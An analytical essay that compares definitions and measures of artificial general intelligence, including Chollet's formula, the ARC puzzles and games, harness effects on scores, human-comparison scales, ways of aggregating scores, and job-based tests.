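François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the learning view quantitative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill the system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. He separated the two because, with enough practice data or hand-written rules, builders can raise a system's performance on almost any fixed task without making it any better at learning a new one.

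The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, the same K as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Let S be the shortest program that does a task to the required standard, and let K(S | X) be the number of bits needed to specify S for someone who already has X. Chollet then defines the following:

- Priors (P) are the share of S that the system already has at the start, which is 1 − K(S | initial system) / K(S).
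- Experience (E) is the relevant information that practice supplies, added up step by step and divided by K(S). A lesson counts only to the extent that it contains something about S that the system does not hold at that moment.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of S still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the practice cases. It is near 0 if repeating what worked in practice is enough, and near 1 if the real task demands something very different.

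For one task and one course of practice, the system earns skill × GD / (P + E). The full measure is

I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) × skill(T) × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over the courses of practice C that bring the system up to the required skill, p(C) is the probability of each course, and w(T) is the value that people place on the task.

Suppose S takes 100 bits to describe and three systems all reach a skill of 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The quick learner and the slow learner both start with 25 of the 100 bits and get the other 75 from practice. The quick learner needs one lesson. The slow learner forgets everything until the fifth lesson, and forgotten information counts as new when it is repeated, so its experience is 5 × 0.75. The primed system's makers built in 75 bits, so it gets only 25 from practice.

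| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Primed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Skill × GD / (P + E) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

All three would get the same mark on an exam that measures only skill. By Chollet's measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one. The primed system has the same total of priors and experience as the quick learner but scores less than half as much. The knowledge its makers built in leaves little of the task new to it, since GD cannot exceed 1 − P. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a system's score more than the same amount of practice does.

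Someone still has to choose which tasks to average over, so this kind of generality depends on that choice, just as Legg and Hutter's depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet chose the range of tasks that humans can learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded to run his tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

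### The grid puzzles

K cannot be computed, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system. Alongside the formula, Chollet published a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is meant to hold the formula's terms constant instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so all test takers should start with similar relevant priors. The small number of examples limits their experience with each puzzle. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official set secret so that memorised answers don't help.

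People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the secret set. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, which is close to the opposite of what Chollet meant by intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that chain several rules together, and people needed about 300 seconds on average, up from about 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Large commercial models have since come close to the maximum score on both tests. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

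*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The ARC Prize Foundation also suspects that the leading models had a great deal of practice beforehand. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. As evidence, the paper cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

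The slip shows that the model was familiar with the format, which is a much smaller advantage than familiarity with the answers. But Chollet's formula puts such familiarity in the denominator, and outsiders can't tell how much of it the model had.

### Games without instructions

In spring 2026 the foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Models learn from the prompt only that they are playing a game and should win. They have to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

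To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test is a rough, workable version of Chollet's K(S | X), since it measures how much of one solution is already contained in another.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions, which include exploratory moves as well as the moves that finally win:

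level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score is the square of the human figure divided by the model's number of actions. If the human figure is 10, a model that needs 20 actions gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring severely penalises blind trial and error. The organisers cap the credit for beating the human figure and give later levels more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. The winner of a preview contest in 2025 used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58%.

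The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two finished it. The human baseline for each level is set by the median player, or one just above the median, among those who completed that level. Typical testers therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

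When the test came out, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for Astra on games the public can't see. Each set used a different harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts. One used the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other used an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

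| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person.

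Other models soon caught up. By late November, ARC Prize listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, in line with the 99.9% from the adapter run, so these scores are comparable with that result and not with the 62.7%. Many cheaper or open models remain near zero, and a high score on the original grid puzzles is not enough to predict a high score on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both score 89% on the puzzles but 2.82% and 0.42% on the games.

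### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

The argument over harnesses began before Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two staff members wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol was failing at simple puzzle games when it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

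ARC Prize answered that its official scores avoid any one company's settings to keep the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. After Astra, it decided to publish both kinds of score. The Next Web interpreted the gap in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Harnesses can contribute very different things, so that reading is too simple. Before the launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With Duke University's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness contains its builders' ideas about how to play, and those ideas suited some games and not others. Voss had made the same point in 2002 about people who select and format a program's data, writing that the additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software".

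The adapter contains nothing about the games. It only lets the model keep its own reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The Decoder reports Chollet's argument that a true AGI should not need task-specific human guidance, and Astra with the adapter meets that standard. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games through the standard interface, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. That skill is reasonable to test, but Astra's scores in the standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, while its scores with the adapter hardly change. The standard harness seems to measure largely how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

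It makes sense for a designer to judge the whole system, because a model can't play anything without software around it, and memory is part of the design. Fair scores for Astra are then 99.9% with a decent memory and 62.7% with a poor one. Quoting either as the score of "the model" leaves out the memory, which changes the result by 37 points.

### What is left after the session

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Astra's weights do not change while it plays, so it keeps what it finds out in its reasoning and in notes, which it writes in a terse shorthand it invented. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. In a separate harness that let it write and run code, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then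 added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. If nobody saves the notes and tools, the next attempt starts from the same weights, without anything Astra found out or built.

This still counts as learning under Chollet's formula, which measures how much experience the system needed to reach a skill, regardless of where the skill is stored or how long it lasts. Voss wanted learning to be cumulative as well, and Wang's adaptation continues for as long as the system runs. Both would want continual learning, which happens during use and keeps what was learned before.

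ARC-AGI-3 tests whether learning builds up from one level to the next within a game, but not from one game to another. A system that remembered every game it had ever played would get the same score as one that forgot each game after finishing it, provided both played equally well. The near-perfect scores are therefore strong evidence that current systems can learn something new quickly, but no evidence that what they learn builds up from one task to another.

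### Objections to measuring learning this way

Chollet's terms are very hard to measure. Nobody knows the shortest program that could do a task like nursing, so nobody can say what fraction of that program a system started with. Comparisons with people add another unknown, because whatever evolution built into the brain counts as a prior. The ARC tests avoid the problem by using tasks where extra knowledge should give little advantage and counting only what happens inside the task.

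This works fairly well for comparing one person with another, but less well for models whose training nobody outside the company can inspect. The finding that Astra needed fewer moves than people leaves out all experience before the first move, including any practice on similar games. The foundation tries to limit such practice by making the secret games harder than the public ones and different in kind. That makes targeted preparation less useful but can't rule it out.

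The action count also leaves out computation, so a model can do any amount of it between moves without raising the count. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. This high cost doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, which is about information, but it does under Wang's, which treats coping with scarce resources as part of intelligence.

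Aguilera Briones objects that this approach may tie the definition of AGI too closely to one class of abstract puzzle, so that the test measures little beyond aptitude for those puzzles. ARC Prize largely concedes this. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real-life tasks. Astra's results on other tests support this caution. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Astra's game scores alongside 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of jobs done by typed command.

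A low score on a test of learning is informative only if the system was able to keep what it learned. The episode with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore weakens a common defence of narrow tests, that failing them proves a lot even though passing proves little. *ARC-AGI-3* had treated scores below 1% as a sign of what models lacked, including the ability to revise a hypothesis or plan under uncertainty, but some of the problem was in the harness. The foundation had ruled out the interface format as the obstacle, but not the harness's lack of memory.

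*On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. It grants that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Speed of learning can miss how far a learner eventually gets. A student who needs twice as long for every chapter but finishes the book may be preferable to one who races through the first half and can't follow the rest. Chollet's formula can account for this if the average includes hard tasks on which the fast student never reaches the required skill, so the result again depends on the choice of tasks.

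### Verdicts on the learning view

The chess program fails under every version of this view. It cannot learn a second skill, and even its skill at chess counts for little if programmers supplied the knowledge, because P is then close to 1 and GD is close to 0.

The fixed expert also fails, despite its ten thousand skills. In Chollet's terms, it is the product of an intelligent process, and any intelligence belongs to whatever trained it. A current language model also stops changing internally when training ends, but Astra can learn from its notes, so it can start a game it has never seen and be good at it minutes or hours later. The fixed expert, by definition, lacks this ability and would not improve.

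Voss and Wang would accept the simple learner as modestly general. Voss's prototype aimed at roughly animal-level ability and left language and abstract thought for later. The simple learner falls far short of the ARC Prize definition because there are many human skills it can never acquire. If it completed the first two levels of every five-level game as efficiently as the human standard and then got stuck, it would score 3/15, or 20%.

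The adult qualifies under all of these definitions, except perhaps Bennett's, and ARC Prize uses people as its standard. An adult playing the games may well score below 50% and do worse than Astra, but will still remember a week later how the games worked and what has happened since.

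## Generality as matching what people can do

Any test of generality needs a set of tasks and a standard for doing them well. Comparing a machine with people roughly provides both, since the tasks are the ones people do and the standard is how well people do them.

People are also the only existing example of general intelligence, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from them for that reason. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a more practical reason. Breadth and ability both come in degrees, so any line between AGI and lesser systems is arbitrary, but the consequences change at the human level. An AI that can do less than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive. One that can do nearly everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce, and it could also take over scientific research. This argument doesn't depend on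 whether human intelligence is truly general.

Defining generality as matching what people can do still leaves open which people a system must match. The main definitions differ a good deal on this, and the choice changes how hard the target is to reach. Todd thinks that beating someone picked at random isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

### The Levels of AGI grid

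Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI before drawing up their chart of performance and generality. They rate what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a machine need not be conscious or think like a person to qualify as AGI. It must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't require them. A system qualifies as soon as it can do the tasks, even if legal or ethical objections keep it out of use.

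| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowds of people working through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
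| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so they counted as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks that a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

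"Skilled adults" are those who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The group therefore changes from task to task, which makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translating and the median accountant at accounting, and no single person can do that across most cognitive work. The standard also depends on how narrowly the skill is described. If the skill is arguing a case, the group includes nearly every adult, and the median is much lower than if the skill is arguing a case before an appeal court, which few adults can do.

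The other axis has only two positions. "Narrow" covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A spelling checker would be narrow, and so would a system that does thousands of unrelated jobs but can't learn another.

### Five degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want a finer scale because they want to forecast what an AI agent will do to the world around it. Problems with a specialised agent are unlikely to spread far beyond its own field, while a general one can carry them from one sector to another. Above a null level for systems that can do nothing, they propose five degrees:

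- **G.1:** The agent masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at this level.
- **G.2:** It masters a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's driverless car belongs here, because driving combines many tasks.
- **G.3:** It works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic. Both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at this level.
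- **G.4:** It works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** It can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Unlike the grid, the scale separates AlphaGo from the driverless car. It is less helpful higher up, where G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to almost half of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the two language models the same degree of generality and distinguish them by a separate property, the complexity of the goals they can pursue.

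The degrees also mix performance with generality. The two lowest require mastery, but G.3 and G.4 require only success, so an agent that plays every board game badly does not clearly fit any degree. None of the five descriptions includes learning new tasks, which Morris and colleagues treat as essential. A system could therefore reach G.4 with a large enough stock of fixed skills.

### Ten abilities and one score

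Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a list of abilities instead of a list of tasks. A system must have at least a well-educated adult's range of mental abilities and be at least as good at using them. The comparison is with one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them, and it excludes physical skills.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a method called factor analysis. Researchers gave many people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory treats each group as the sign of an ability. It places dozens of narrow abilities under a smaller number of broad ones, with general intelligence above them all. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory at least loosely.

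Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each one 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | An example of what it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
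| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tracing a path through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
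| Auditory processing | Telling which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Anyone can give a system the tasks and mark the answers by hand, so two graders may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable.

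The scores date from 2025, and no newer ones seem to exist on this scale. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. For example, GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction, which means finding the rule behind examples. The ARC grid puzzles test this kind of reasoning, and leading models have since come close to the maximum score on them. The 57% score therefore probably understates what the systems of late 2026 can do, by an unknown amount.

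A designer can learn more from the gaps in a model's abilities than from its total score. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the abilities on which the two models lost many points by the size of the advance each one needs: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

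Developers can partly make up for the zero in memory storage by keeping a whole project in the model's context, the text it can process at once. They can also make up for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail when a task builds up weeks of experience, and that people who mistake a workaround for the ability itself will misjudge how close AGI is.

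Their tests, however, mostly check results. In a typical test, the system must repeat an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. A system that wrote the address down and looked it up would pass, and it should pass under the principle Morris and colleagues adopt, that only capability matters. It is sensible to count notes and files as memory where they work, and to make the tests long enough to show where those records stop working.

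### How to combine the ten numbers

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so full marks in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is a good reason not to use an arithmetic mean.

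Written as percentages, GPT-5's results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Three simple ways to combine scores s₁ to s₁₀ are:

- arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10, which gives 57%
- geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10), which gives 0%
- minimum = the lowest of the ten, which also gives 0%

Nearly all of the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means comes from the memory storage score. The other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%.

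Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses the generalised mean

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't pick one value but averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This coherence score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

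Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0, because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends largely on the size of that number. A thousandth of the full score gives a geometric mean of 31%, a millionth gives 15%, and a billionth gives 8%. Nothing about GPT-5 gives a reason to choose one of these over another. The coherence score depends much less on this choice, and with a true zero it is still about 22%. Fourati also starts from a total of 58%, not 57%.

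The next table shows how the formulas' results would change if only GPT-5's memory storage improved. Fourati uses the 30% case to illustrate a possible successor.

| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Coherence score | 22 | 36 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 30 |

An improvement from 0% to 1% is too small for any grader to measure reliably, yet it adds 39 points to the geometric mean and 14 to the coherence score. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, since it barely changes when a system with no lasting memory gains a usable one.

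Fourati supports the coherence scores by pointing out that they resemble the models' results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The resemblance is weak evidence because the comparison uses a different test for each model and neither test measures how balanced a system is.

A deeper problem with all the strict rules is that they treat every ability as equally indispensable. A deaf adult scores zero for auditory processing and so, even with full marks for everything else, would have a geometric mean of 0% and a coherence score of about 36%, despite being generally intelligent by any ordinary standard. Losing the ability to form new memories is far more disabling than deafness, but the formulas treat the two losses identically. A designer would do better to set a separate minimum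 for each ability the system can't do without, and to let strengths offset weaknesses among the rest.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, has no overall total. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movement
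- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. The framework recommends measuring speed throughout but does not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware.

Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out so that developers can't see them or train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages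 form the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten is "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", but they don't say that it would be AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

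Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than matching an average person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A system with this profile would therefore have fewer weak spots than most people in the sample.

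The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning is the most important of the ten if generality means the ability to learn.

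Another difficulty is that an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. Google DeepMind has since made a test of this, Humanity's First Exam, which checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across repeated attempts and slight changes (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Two systems could have the same average score on such questions even if one always failed the same few and the other failed unpredictably, but users could plan around only the first system's failures.

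Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model is often hard to separate from the rest and would behave differently without it. They admit the odd result that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem. A commenter on Todd's essay went further and called any human standard arbitrary, because an expert can do so much more with mathematical software than with a pencil. A human standard becomes usable once someone specifies the tools and time allowed, but few definitions of AGI do.

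### Minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, who once proposed with Marcus Hutter to score agents across every computable environment, now describes AGI by comparison with what people can do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

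Full AGI has to match what humanity can do collectively, since hardly anyone has produced an important theory, let alone a great symphony as well. Ordinary people meet the standard for Minimal AGI, so it is much closer to a basic model. It may also be easier to reach than Competent AGI on the grid, if "typically perform" refers to the everyday version of a task rather than the one a skilled worker does for a living.

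Legg's proposed test has two parts. First, the system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Then teams of people get full access to every detail of the system and spend months looking for something people can typically do that it can't. If they find nothing, the system has reached the goal. Morris and colleagues similarly say that identifying such tasks is enough to show that a system is not an AGI of a given level.

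The search compensates for the impossibility of listing every human task, and it is hard to prepare for because the developers don't know where the teams will look. But it tests only whether a system has reached the goal. Every system that falls short fails, and the verdict alone doesn't show how close it came. The list of weaknesses the teams find would be more useful to a designer.

### Jobs as the measure

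Paid jobs provide a list of tasks for comparing machines with people. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an employment test. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that the fraction of those jobs machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level intelligence. He wanted researchers to build systems that people could teach, rather than write a separate program for every job.

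OpenAI's charter uses a similar idea but requires a system to outperform humans at most of the work, not just do it acceptably. Todd takes this to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job. Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at the Exceptional level of their grid, two levels above Competent. They like that it ignores how a system works and that money is at least measurable. But they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a capable system may earn nothing if laws or customs keep it out of work.

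Hendrycks and colleagues use "AGI" only for human-level cognition and "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They argue that profit is a particularly bad sign of generality, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once gave the term "AGI" legal force. As Willison describes it, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI would also have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the expert panel verified AGI. As late as February 2026, the companies said their contractual definition had not changed.

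The amendment that OpenAI published in April 2026 replaced these conditions with dates, and Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032. Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to work out what the two companies owe each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the change in September. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports him as saying that the term is no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and is more of a mission-related or spiritual concept.

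A more general problem with job-based definitions is that the set of paid jobs changes, partly because of the machines. Suppose people do 100 kinds of job and a machine can do 60 of them, so it scores 60%. Employers hand those 60 jobs to machines, and 20 new kinds of job appear that only people can do. People now do 60 kinds of job and the machine can do none of them, so its score drops to zero, although it can still do everything it could before. Weighting jobs by pay makes this worse, because the pay for a task tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply.

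One reply is to fix the list of jobs at a certain date. That keeps scores comparable, but over time more of the listed jobs become obsolete and the list misses new ones. A better reply follows from Nilsson's interest in systems that people can teach. Workers who lose a job often train for another, so an employment test could include jobs that didn't exist when the machine was built. The test would then measure learning as well as existing skill, and changes in the job market would provide new jobs to test.

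### What a human test measures in a machine

A psychological test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Morris and colleagues doubt that many psychological tests would have it when machines take them, and they want somebody to check before using them this way.

Their doubt has a good basis. A short memory test reveals a lot about a person because people who do well on it also tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Researchers found this pattern through factor analysis of people's test results, and it may not hold for machines. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, and full marks for holding text in working memory but only a quarter for images. Its result on one of these tests would have been a poor guide to the others.

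Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found that AI systems' capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. This suggests that machine abilities have something in common. But even if mathematics and memory scores both rise with computing power from one model to the next, a given model's mathematics score may not reliably indicate how good its memory is.

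A stronger defence is to drop the inference and treat each test as a sample of what the designer wants. If a household assistant has to remember an address from this morning, asking it for the address is a fair test, whatever the result implies about its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly take this approach. They test many narrow abilities directly and treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest rewording questions in case a model has seen them in training, and Burnell and colleagues go further with private questions.

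This defence doesn't solve the problem of coverage. Factor analysis finds abilities on which people differ. If every healthy adult can do something, they all get the same mark, and the analysis can't identify it as an ability. A list of abilities based on factor analysis may therefore leave out the things people find easiest, some of which are hard for machines. Both teams partly correct for this. Hendrycks and colleagues add questions about common sense, and Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Legg's months of open searching would help more, because the searchers don't need a theory of human intelligence to notice that a system can't do something ordinary.

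Burnell and colleagues also concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They reasonably expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks. To find out how weak its planning can be before it fails at a particular job, researchers have to run trials on that job.

### Verdicts by human standards

The four test cases come out very differently depending on which human standard applies.

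| System | Levels of AGI grid | Scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Ten-ability score | Paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Superhuman, narrow | G.1 | About 0% | None |
| Fixed expert | Expert, narrow | G.3 or G.4 | At most 90% | Many, until the jobs change |
| Simple learner | No suitable cell | Unclear | Low | Few or none |
| Adult | Emerging on most tasks | G.4 at best | Below 100% | One, and others after training |

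The chess program is the easy case. It belongs next to Stockfish on the grid, and no human standard makes it general.

The fixed expert does better here than when learning is the criterion. If its ten thousand tasks include most paid work, it passes an employment test immediately. It stays in the narrow column of the grid only because it can't learn new skills. On the ten-ability score, it loses all 10 points for memory storage, and more if its tasks don't cover reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Its average could still be as high as 90%, which would make it look nearly general and shows why the average needs a minimum beside it.

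The simple learner, by contrast, can learn, as the general column requires, but without language it does worse than an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks. It therefore falls short of Emerging, and the only lower level is for things that are not AI. It would earn some points for memory and perhaps for vision, but none for reading, writing or mathematics. Human standards thus give almost no credit to a system that generalises well at a low level, which is a serious drawback for measuring early progress.

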